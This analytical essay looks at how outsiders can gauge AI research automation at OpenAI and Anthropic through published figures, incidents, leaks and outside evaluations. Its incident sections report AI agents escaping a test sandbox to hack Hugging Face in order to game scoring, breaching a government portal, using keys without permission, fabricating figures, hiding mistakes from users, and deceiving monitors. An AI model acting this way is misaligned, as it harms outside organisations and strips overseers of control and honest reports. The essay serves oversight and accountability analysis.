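OpenAI's other September figures suggest how much direction the intern needed. In the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Only a tiny part of the agents' output was high-level planning. In mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation, but eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI had not shown that this produced 3.1 times as much science. Researchers were running more experiments than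 ever, but they also had much more computing power.

### OpenAI's November disclosures

In its second report with the main title *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November, OpenAI said that agents had become much better at finishing research tasks on their own.

| Time the task would take a person | Success without help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

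OpenAI met its target of an AI intern capable of several days' work, but the definition allowed the intern to work under direction and with a lot of help. An outsider who heard in September that the company had such an intern might be surprised that agents still failed to finish most half-day tasks alone in October.

Agents did far better at some work than at other work. They succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve finished models. OpenAI warned that part of the overall improvement might come from changes in what researchers hand over, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes. In an extreme case, suppose researchers at first gave agents only the second kind of task, then switched 39% of the tasks to monitoring. The success rate would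 rise from 25% to

0.39 × 79% + 0.61 × 25% = 46%

without any improvement in the agents. The bias could also run the other way, if researchers respond to better agents by giving them harder work.

The use of agents grew faster than their success. Infobae reports that agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. September's figure of 3.1 isn't directly comparable because it was per day of human work. If researchers work five days a week, 5.7 per calendar day is about 8 per working day. Use is then about 2.6 times its August level, not the 1.8 times you get by dividing one published figure by the other.

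OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas behind two models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, researchers who worked on pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) credited every core idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the report, some pretraining researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said their own idea had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later training and in safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These are only a handful of recollections, and people may misremember where an idea began, but little other evidence has been published on who shapes the direction of research.

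In a separate disclosure that month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal measurements of pretraining progress and proposed that all developers use the same metric, perplexity. A model reads text it has not trained on and assigns a probability to each next token, which is a word or part of one. If p<sub>i</sub> is the probability it gave to the token that really came next, then over N tokens

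log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p<sub>i</sub>.

A lower perplexity score means that the model assigned a higher probability to the text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify disclosing them. In theory, the risk of helping competitors keeps companies from disclosing such information.

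Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The data then show a large improvement by GPT-6.2 and another in an unreleased model. An outsider relying on perplexity alone would have missed most of the progress up to late 2025, because it came from later stages of training. Scores also depend on how each developer divides text into tokens, which makes companies hard to compare. The measurements give outsiders an early view of a model they can't use, but don't show how much of it AI built.

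### Why the figures can't be combined

| Self-report | What it counts | Measured against | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2026, 26% | Work that Claude leads | AI research and development work | Supervise |
| Anthropic, May 2026, over 80% | Code that Claude wrote | Code that staff merged | Not part of the figure |
| Google, October 2024, over 25% | Code that AI generated | New code | Review and accept |
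| Anthropic, August 2026, 30,000 | Agents running at once | Nothing | Not part of the figure |
| OpenAI, August 2026, 3.1 | Eight-hour days of agent time | Days of human work in research | Not part of the figure |
| OpenAI, September 2026, "intern" | Ability to do well-defined tasks | Its own definition | Direct |
| OpenAI, October 2026, 46% | Tasks that agents finished alone | Tasks of two to four hours | Set the task |

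The share of code that AI writes is different from the share of work that it leads. Claude may write all the code for a task that an engineer directs closely, which would count as collaboration. It may also lead a task that involves no code, such as answering a technical question. So if coding makes up 30% of the work of building a model and AI writes 80% of the code, multiplying the two gives 24%, but this does not confirm that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's work.

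Comparisons between companies are also unreliable. If Anthropic's 30,000 agents ran around the clock, they would work 90,000 eight-hour days every calendar day. Divided among, say, 5,000 researchers and engineers, that is 18 eight-hour days of agent work per person, several times OpenAI's figure. The gap might reflect a real difference in automation, or differences in what each company counts as an agent and how long an agent can sit idle before the company stops counting it.

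### How much faster research has become

If AI were doing a large part of the research, outsiders might expect better models to arrive faster. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls in October, Anthropic staff using its best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Such polls are weak evidence, because people answer them quickly and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company.

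Estimates of Anthropic's overall pace are much lower. In September the company had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the technical document it published with Claude Opus 5.5 that month. The document for a later model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7 times. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and reported in November that benchmark scores had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher than Anthropic's because METR included unreleased models.

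METR's estimate partly supersedes Anthropic's September finding, though the two are closer than they look. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace of progress rose by 90% in total and AI caused 80% of that increase, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is still less than a doubling, but METR would not be surprised if the total speedup were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. Outsiders who used only public models would have seen less acceleration than there was.

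OpenAI's figures also show a smaller change in results than in activity. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of Epoch AI's capability index, while Epoch AI puts progress at 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is 17% higher, although the two measurements cover different periods. Some of the effect of the extra agents may appear only in later models.

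In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that agents manage much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends imply. He thinks the gap is widening. He makes little use of Anthropic's data because, he says, the company has released less detail than OpenAI. His argument is a good reason to doubt forecasts of imminent full automation, but a weaker reason to doubt that companies are delegating work to agents, since an organisation can stop checking short tasks as easily as long ones.

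Companies also have mixed motives for the numbers they publish. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares when METR's report appeared (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026), and investors may welcome fast progress. At OpenAI, Pachocki called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules at the same time as the company published its September figures (Kahn, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, 2026). High numbers can help raise money or make the case for regulation, and low ones can reassure a regulator. An outsider can't correct for the bias without knowing which motive mattered most.

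### Signs of a shift in control

OpenAI's record of how often people intervene in an agent's work comes closer to measuring control than a count of agents does. But interventions could fall either because agents make fewer mistakes or because people catch fewer of them. Suppose agents make a serious mistake in 10% of tasks and people catch 80% of those mistakes, so people intervene in 8% of tasks. If they intervene in only 4% a year later, the mistake rate could have fallen to 5%, or people could be catching only 40% of the mistakes.

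| What changed | Tasks with a mistake | Mistakes people catch | Interventions | Mistakes that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 80% | 8% | 2% |
| Agents improved | 5% | 80% | 4% | 1% |
| People checked less | 10% | 40% | 4% | 6% |

A company could tell the two apart by planting known mistakes in agents' work and measuring what share its staff catch. If that share fell from 80% to 40%, people would have lost much of their control even though all work still needed their approval. Neither company's published figures include such a test.

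Another sign is whether people can withdraw an AI system after they have come to rely on it. In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra after finding early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the computing power that researchers gave to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training work OpenAI analysed. Managers could evidently still limit the use of a particular model. But researchers made up for about 85% of the fall by giving more computing power to other models, so the restriction mostly moved the work elsewhere.

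Restricting one model is also easier than doing without agents. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help colleagues with failed experiments. Attendance fell during 2026 as researchers took their problems to agents, and one team stopped holding the sessions. In the November survey, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months. The trade was hypothetical, so the answers may be too high. But they suggest that removing the agents would already set research back, even in teams where people still choose every research priority.

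## Incidents, leaks and resignations in 2026

Developers choose when to publish figures on their own automation, but they have less control over when incidents become known, because a victim may notice first. In 2026 AI systems that OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were training or testing did things that nobody had asked for, sometimes on other organisations' computers. Many of these incidents have known dates, so their visibility lag can be measured. The lag includes the time the developer takes to notice the incident, then to tell the affected party, and the time before the public hears.

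### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to stay inside a closed environment, but between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mostly in an attempt to cheat on the test. The model that did most of this was for internal use only. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares such a case to a new aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and hits people who weren't passengers.

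Outsiders knew about the attack four days before OpenAI knew of its own part in it. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, which was a customer, contacted Hugging Face to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its agents, and on 20 July it found evidence linking them to the attack. It told Hugging Face that day and the public the day after.

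Some people at OpenAI had seen warning signs much earlier, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report.

- In late May, one team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a test of the models' hacking skills, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test.
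- On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security incident after a second alert. It fixed the problems it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders responsible for the response did not yet understand what the agents' messages meant.

When OpenAI "knew" therefore depends on which people count as OpenAI. The on-call team had the authority to stop the test in June, but apparently did not understand the agents' actions well enough to see why it should, so it did not have full oversight as Chan and colleagues define it. OpenAI accepts that some early signs could have led it to respond sooner.

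METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, published a 91-page analysis on 26 August. They found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored. OpenAI says that most of them already had the answer they needed and that the attack did not improve their scores.

This outside investigation was unusually detailed, but OpenAI had asked the two groups to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That week includes the attack but not the signs in May or the alert in June, for which outsiders had to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that two researchers who had reviewed the agents' activity later told Reuters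 that agents had already targeted two Hugging Face accounts in mid-May.

### The Australian Medicare portal

After the attack, OpenAI searched the records of billions of earlier agent runs for similar behaviour. It found that on 18 June an internal agent researching medical spending had got into non-public files on an Australian government website. The site publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

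Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from the breach on 18 June to OpenAI's email on 10 September. In Australian time the breach happened early on 19 June, so the gap was 83 days. The public learned of it on 24 September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it from New York, where it was still the 23rd. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives dates that divide the delay into three periods.

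| Period (Australian dates) | What was happening | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | OpenAI had not recorded the breach | 54 |
| 12 August to 10 September | OpenAI knew but had not told Australia | 29 |
| 10 to 24 September | Australia had OpenAI's email but the public did not know | 14 |

OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August and may have known about it a little earlier. If it had told the public that day, people would have learned of it only about six weeks sooner, and the first 54 days of the delay would have remained. Better monitoring might have shortened those 54 days, but a duty to report could not have, because it applies only to what a company has already discovered.

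Australia was responsible for the final two weeks of the delay. OpenAI emailed an inbox for tips from the public, and staff first saw the message a day and a half later. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute. Officials' messages show they worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. Once a government knows about an incident, it may have its own reasons to delay telling citizens. Information Age could reconstruct these dates only because the government released almost 100 pages of correspondence on 23 November, after a senator asked for them.

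### Six incidents that OpenAI disclosed

On 16 September OpenAI published reports on six other incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes what the models did. The discovery dates in the table come from Financial Express, and most of the event dates come from Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* and The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

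| What a model did | When it happened | When OpenAI discovered it | Days from discovery to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a file online so that it could cite it | October 2025 | 25 May 2026 | 114 |
| Shared a workbook online against instructions | April 2026 | 16 April | 153 |
| Used an access key without permission, then made up figures | 15 May | 25 May | 114 |
| Exchanged messages between separate training runs | May | 25 May | 114 |
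| Told itself to hide mistakes from the user | During training of GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 69 |
| Added unrelated instructions to its own summaries | 18 July | 9 August | 38 |

The median time from discovery to publication was 114 days, although in August OpenAI had already described the messages between training runs. The file that a model put online in October 2025 went unnoticed for about seven months. In most of the other cases with a known date, OpenAI noticed within about three weeks, so most of the delay before publication came after it knew.

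OpenAI announced new targets along with the six reports. It now aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve, or about 16 calendar days. It set no target for complicated cases, which generally include those that affect other organisations. The Medicare breach is one of these, which probably explains why OpenAI left it out of the September reports, even though the company had emailed Australia six days earlier. Some delay is reasonable because announcing a weakness before its owner has fixed it helps attackers, but the new targets set no deadline for the incidents that matter most to outsiders.

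According to Mediafax, one of the reports also stated that monitors flagged 2.15% of GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries during training for containing instructions to hide mistakes or for similar behaviour. The figure for the later GPT-6 Astra was 0.27%. Rates like these show better than single cases whether a problem is growing, if the monitors detect it equally well in both models.

### The dates compared

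Journalists and other companies also revealed cases. In early September Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a disused German wiki in the spring, and that OpenAI officials had known but decided not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the takeover was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI "misalignment" incidents after Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a library of software packages, only after others had reported it.

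Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests that went back to April. In September Google confirmed an incident from May. Dashes in the table mark missing dates.

| Case | Event | Developer knew | Affected party knew | Public learned | Public's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July | 16 July (attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | 5 and 10 days |
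| Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September | 97 days |
| Test results posted on GitHub | By mid-May | – | – | 20 July | At least 10 weeks |
| German wiki | Spring | – | – | Early September | At least 3 months |
| Anthropic's tests | From April | – | – | 30 July | Up to 4 months |
| Google | May | – | – | September | About 4 months |
| OpenAI's six reports | October 2025 to July 2026 | 16 April to 9 August | – | 16 September | 2 to 11 months |

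In the GitHub case, an unreleased OpenAI model published its test results on the code-sharing site despite instructions to keep them private. The results were on a public website throughout those ten weeks or more. Transformer points out that OpenAI had meanwhile celebrated the same model's success in mathematics without mentioning its misbehaviour. OpenAI did withdraw the model, which somewhat hindered its own research, and returned it to internal use once it had better safeguards.

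Anthropic reported more incidents in October. According to Ta Nea's *OpenAI και Anthropic έφτιαξαν μοντέλα AI που τρέμουν να βγάλουν στην αγορά* (2026), the company said the incidents had limited impact and did not involve customer data.

### What employees told the public

Outsiders can also learn from leaks. In March 2026 a data leak revealed that Anthropic had an unreleased model, later known as Mythos. Draft documents described it as far ahead of any other model in cyber capabilities, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms leaked model marks a step change in reasoning*. Anthropic then confirmed the model existed. The leak gave outsiders an early view of what the model could do, but didn't show what work Anthropic's staff had handed to it.

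Employees have mostly revealed opinions. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that researchers left both Anthropic and OpenAI in February with public warnings. In July employees of frontier developers published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026), its 1,386 signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of AI development, but did not ask for a slowdown now.

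The letter was hardly whistleblowing, because the bosses signed it. It gave outsiders no date or incident to investigate, but it did make concern about the pace of development harder to dismiss as the view of a few discontented employees.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that executives toned down their fears for the press but expressed them in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads some of Anthropic's safety research, publicly agreed with him, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). If Coxon is right about the executives, companies' public statements understate what their leaders believe, and outsiders could hardly learn this elsewhere. But he was reporting private conversations that nobody else can check.

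His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. The following week, California's governor ordered state agencies to draft stronger safety recommendations, and two members of Congress proposed a ban on artificial superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years. Scripps News says the resignation amplified the debate, but OpenAI's six reports and Amodei's call to slow down came out at about the same time, so it isn't possible to say how much each contributed. Publicity can evidently move politicians quickly even when it contains few new facts, though the governor's order called for recommendations rather than rules.

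### The Axios report of 24 November

Unlike the letter and the resignation, Mills's report for Axios made claims about particular models. More than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic and OpenAI said both companies had unreleased models far more capable than their public ones. They said some of these models hid their reasoning or gave false explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only or to stop training new ones, though some thought the problems could be fixed.

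Mathematicians have checked one piece of evidence that the unreleased models are stronger. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge used a research version of Claude to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. According to the article, the communities behind Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer, and its library Mathlib said they had verified the proof. This supports the claim that the model is stronger at mathematics, but it doesn't show that the model is hard to control.

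The size of the gap is less certain. If the index that Brinton used rises as fast as Epoch AI's, the 5-point lead he found at Anthropic up to late September equalled roughly four months of progress. The gap may have grown by November, or the sources may have had a few exceptional models in mind.

Both companies replied to Axios, but neither company confirmed or denied the gap in the replies that Infobae and Exame reported. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Neither announced that it would stop releasing models. OpenAI had released two new models on 17 November and another version of one of them on 23 November, the day before the report, while some of its staff questioned whether its next models could ever be released safely.

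The report names none of the employees, as International Business Times UK notes, so readers can't tell how senior they are or what they have seen. Twenty-four people could be a small minority at two large companies. A claim that a product is too powerful to sell can also work as advertising, although these sources criticised their employers too. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are* reports that several of them accused executives of losing touch with the risks and feared the executives would put profit first.

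The commentator Andrew Curran wrote that attitudes among people he knew at AI laboratories had begun to change in June. If so, the concern took about a month to appear in a public letter and five months to appear in a detailed press report. Representative Greg Casar wanted the public to hear directly from the employees. Sworn testimony could turn anonymous claims into evidence that legislators can question, but it would take time and employees would have to come forward.

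### Do incidents come out within months?

One reading of 2026 is that outsiders learn about incidents fairly quickly. All the cases in the table became public within a year, and most within about five months, far sooner than the truth about Horizon. Victims, journalists, a government and the developers themselves each revealed some of them. The attack on Hugging Face also prompted the review that found the Medicare breach.

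Disclosure may be getting faster too. OpenAI reported within a week that an internal system had gained limited internet access on 20 September. The company responded by pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. If this reporting speed is typical, the case for waiting looks strong. In the timing model, a lag of 97 days leaves leverage at 0.91, and waiting yields 16.2, compared with 10 for acting now.

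On the other reading, these cases came out largely by luck. Hugging Face noticed that somebody had broken in, but the Australian agency apparently did not, and learned of the breach only from OpenAI's email. If the July attack had failed, OpenAI might never have searched its old records. OpenAI also kept quiet about the German wiki until Reuters reported it. It described its six reports as an initial set, not a full account of the cases it knew about.

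The short lags also partly reflect when the incidents were counted. An incident from 2026 that is public by late November cannot have a lag of more than eleven months. Suppose AI developers have 20 incidents a month from January to November, of which ten become public after two months and ten after two years. At the end of November, 90 of the 220 incidents are public, all with a lag of two months. The average lag for the known cases is therefore two months, while the average for all 220 is 13 months.

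Some incidents may never come out at all. If only a share s of harmful changes ever becomes known, each after 97 days, the gain from waiting in the timing model falls to

s × 16.2.

Waiting is then better than acting now only if s is above about 62%. Two people could agree on every date in the table and still disagree about whether to wait, because they disagree about whether most incidents become public.

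Outsiders cannot count undisclosed incidents directly, but they can estimate the number the way biologists estimate the fish in a lake, by taking two samples and seeing how many fish appear in both. If companies disclosed 12 incidents, journalists found 10, and 4 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 12 × 10/4 = 30, of which 12 would be on neither list. The method works only if the two lists are independent, and companies sometimes disclose a case because a journalist has found it. That makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. An incident that leaves no trace outside the company is also likely to be missing from both lists. Outsiders with access to a random sample of a developer's records could make a better estimate.

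Even a complete list of incidents would leave out most delegation. The cases of 2026 came to light because an AI system did something it wasn't supposed to, which gave a victim, a monitor or a journalist something to find. A team that stops reading the code its agents write may break no rule and harm nobody.

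## Inspections by outside evaluators

An inspector can ask a team whether anyone still reads the code its AI agents write, even if nothing has gone wrong. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine how they used AI internally. METR called this a pilot and published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR assessed whether AI agents inside the four companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any person's knowledge or permission. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026.

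1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of their reasoning. It also supplied unpublished facts about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast its research was progressing.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its unpublished facts METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote a joint public report and released it on 19 May.

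METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but not a highly robust one. It also found that agents did significant engineering work at the companies (*Progress Report*, 2026). This finding supports premise 1 and comes from an outside evaluator, although METR relied partly on what the developers told it. It doesn't show who approved the agents' work.

The inspection examined companies rather than particular models, and its dates didn't depend on a product launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives a good reason for this approach: many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. For example, testing a finished model can't show whether anybody reads the model's work.

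METR's report came out 64 days after the assessment period ended and 92 days after it began. In the timing model, a lag that short favours waiting. But the report covers only one month, and METR planned only tentatively to repeat the exercise in late 2026. METR's *Featured Research* lists no second round up to late August, and the assessments METR published in October and November covered only Anthropic, so METR had apparently not published a second four-company report by late November. If METR ran one from 16 November to 16 December and again took 64 days to publish, outsiders would learn in February 2027 about a change a company made on 17 March 2026, eleven months earlier.

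### What the limits do to the evidence

None of the four companies could veto the public report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. However, METR acknowledged that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

Until it approved the use of its unpublished facts, any company could leave without the public hearing about it. This makes a company's absence hard to interpret. Suppose METR invites 100 companies and doesn't invite another 100, and 30% of each group have a serious problem. Half of the invited companies with a problem leave, as do 10% of those without one, so 22 leave, 15 of them with a problem. If the departures were public, outsiders would put the chance that a departed company had a problem at 68%. If they can't tell the 22 from the 100 that METR never invited, they see 122 absent companies, 45 of which have a problem, and the chance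 is only 37%. A company with something to hide can therefore leave without attracting much suspicion. The companies that stay also look better than the industry as a whole, because only 19% of them have a problem.

Companies could also redact or anonymise their own unpublished information. METR says that, apart from what it noted in the report, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. That assurance helps readers who share METR's question and trust its judgement, but is less helpful to those with a different question. If a company had removed the fact that one of its teams no longer reads agents' code, METR might reasonably have considered this irrelevant to the risk of a rogue deployment, even though an outsider who wants to know who makes decisions would need it.

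METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Suppose the report had said that people at one of the four rarely checked agents' work, without naming the company. A customer of any of them would have known only that there was a one-in-four chance it was their supplier. The careless company would have shared the blame with three careful ones, much as the worst insurer in the disclosure example gains when investors value all three at the average. A careful company could try to distinguish itself by publishing its private report, but that would invite the comparison METR had tried to avoid.

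METR also says its need for good relations with companies affected its judgement. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it objected to relatively few redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main question. The absence of criticism is therefore weaker evidence that a company has no faults. Suppose an outsider thinks there is an even chance that a company has some minor fault. If METR would report such a fault 90% of the time, finding no mention of it cuts the chance to 9%. If METR would report it only 60% of the time, finding no mention cuts the chance only to 29%.

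METR has good reason to stay on friendly terms with Anthropic, which makes any criticism it does publish more credible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The public learned of this disagreement almost four months after 15 July.

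### The pledges of September 2026

In September Amodei promised that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators who could publish their key findings "without editorial control". Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that calls for independent evaluation but doesn't specify how to carry it out.

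The promises proved hard to turn into contracts. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October because they worried that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports. More than 200 researchers had signed a letter calling for evaluators to have broad access, control over their own findings and protection from retaliation.

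Anthropic announced its terms for METR on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have offices, company equipment and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto findings, and METR can object to a redaction in public without revealing what it covers. Clubic adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues.

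This was a real change. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a METR assessment published five days later, was made under older terms that would have let Anthropic block it entirely, though Anthropic redacted nothing. Other evaluators still have weaker rights than METR's embedded team. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

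OpenAI's agreements with four organisations, announced on 16 November, offer less than Altman had promised. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks on site from early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the laboratory's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce will test at least one model that only OpenAI's staff can use, but it can't publish results for such models, so the public will learn only about models it can already use. The unredacted report, including those results, will go to the safety committee of the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

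Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo Research's terms, which restrict what evaluators can do with conversations. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that her team no longer reads its agents' code. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from review records. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

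The engineer might also hesitate to speak. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the evaluators can read the company's Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. Mowshowitz thinks the firings could discourage others from talking.

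| Inspection | What evaluators can see | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|
| METR at four companies, February–March | Best internal models and unpublished facts about their use | Disclosure of its own unpublished facts |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Redactions in narrow categories |
| Apollo at OpenAI, four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Redactions, and which staff Apollo can interview freely |
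| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | A handful of models and selected safety tests | Redactions, and all results for internal-only models |

METR's new assessment at OpenAI will at first cover only the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a late stage of training. Goodfire, the fourth organisation, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary agreements but notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. That check would come closest to showing whether people still make the decisions that company policy assigns to them.

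### Deep access and hidden evidence

An evaluator with deep access may still be able to tell the public rather little. METR based its November estimate of Anthropic's acceleration on work it did at the company between 12 August and 29 October. According to ETV Bharat, this work began before the September pledges and is separate from the embedded team, but it shows what deep access can produce. The Indian Express reports that METR gave outsiders rough training dates for three unreleased models, one of which had finished training in July, at least three months before the estimate. According to Infobae, METR was told that AI mostly assisted with research and made few fully autonomous contributions. That is evidence about whether people or AI directed the research, although interviews with staff are partly the company's own account.

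Readers can check little of this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the missing details could help other developers speed up. This is the disclosure cost from the economic models, except that Anthropic presents it as a danger to the public as well as to its own business.

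Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains why a trusted verdict may not be enough. An accountant can certify a company's accounts because accountants agree on what the accounts should contain. Researchers have no settled method for measuring whether an advanced AI might undermine human control, so other experts need the evidence itself to develop one. METR acknowledges that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to interpret much of what Anthropic redacted. The public therefore has to rely on a few people's judgement of evidence that those people find ambiguous.

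Payment also raises doubts about an evaluator's independence. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, and Transluce is accepting none from OpenAI for its pilot. But Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, although Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Refusing payment doesn't make METR fully independent either, because it still needs companies to give it access for future assessments.

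### Inspectors with a legal right of entry

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bases at least two inspectors at each operating nuclear power plant. Federal rules require the plant's owner to give them an office and the same immediate access as a regular employee. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. The NRC publishes most of its inspection reports and can fine the owner or order the reactor to shut down.

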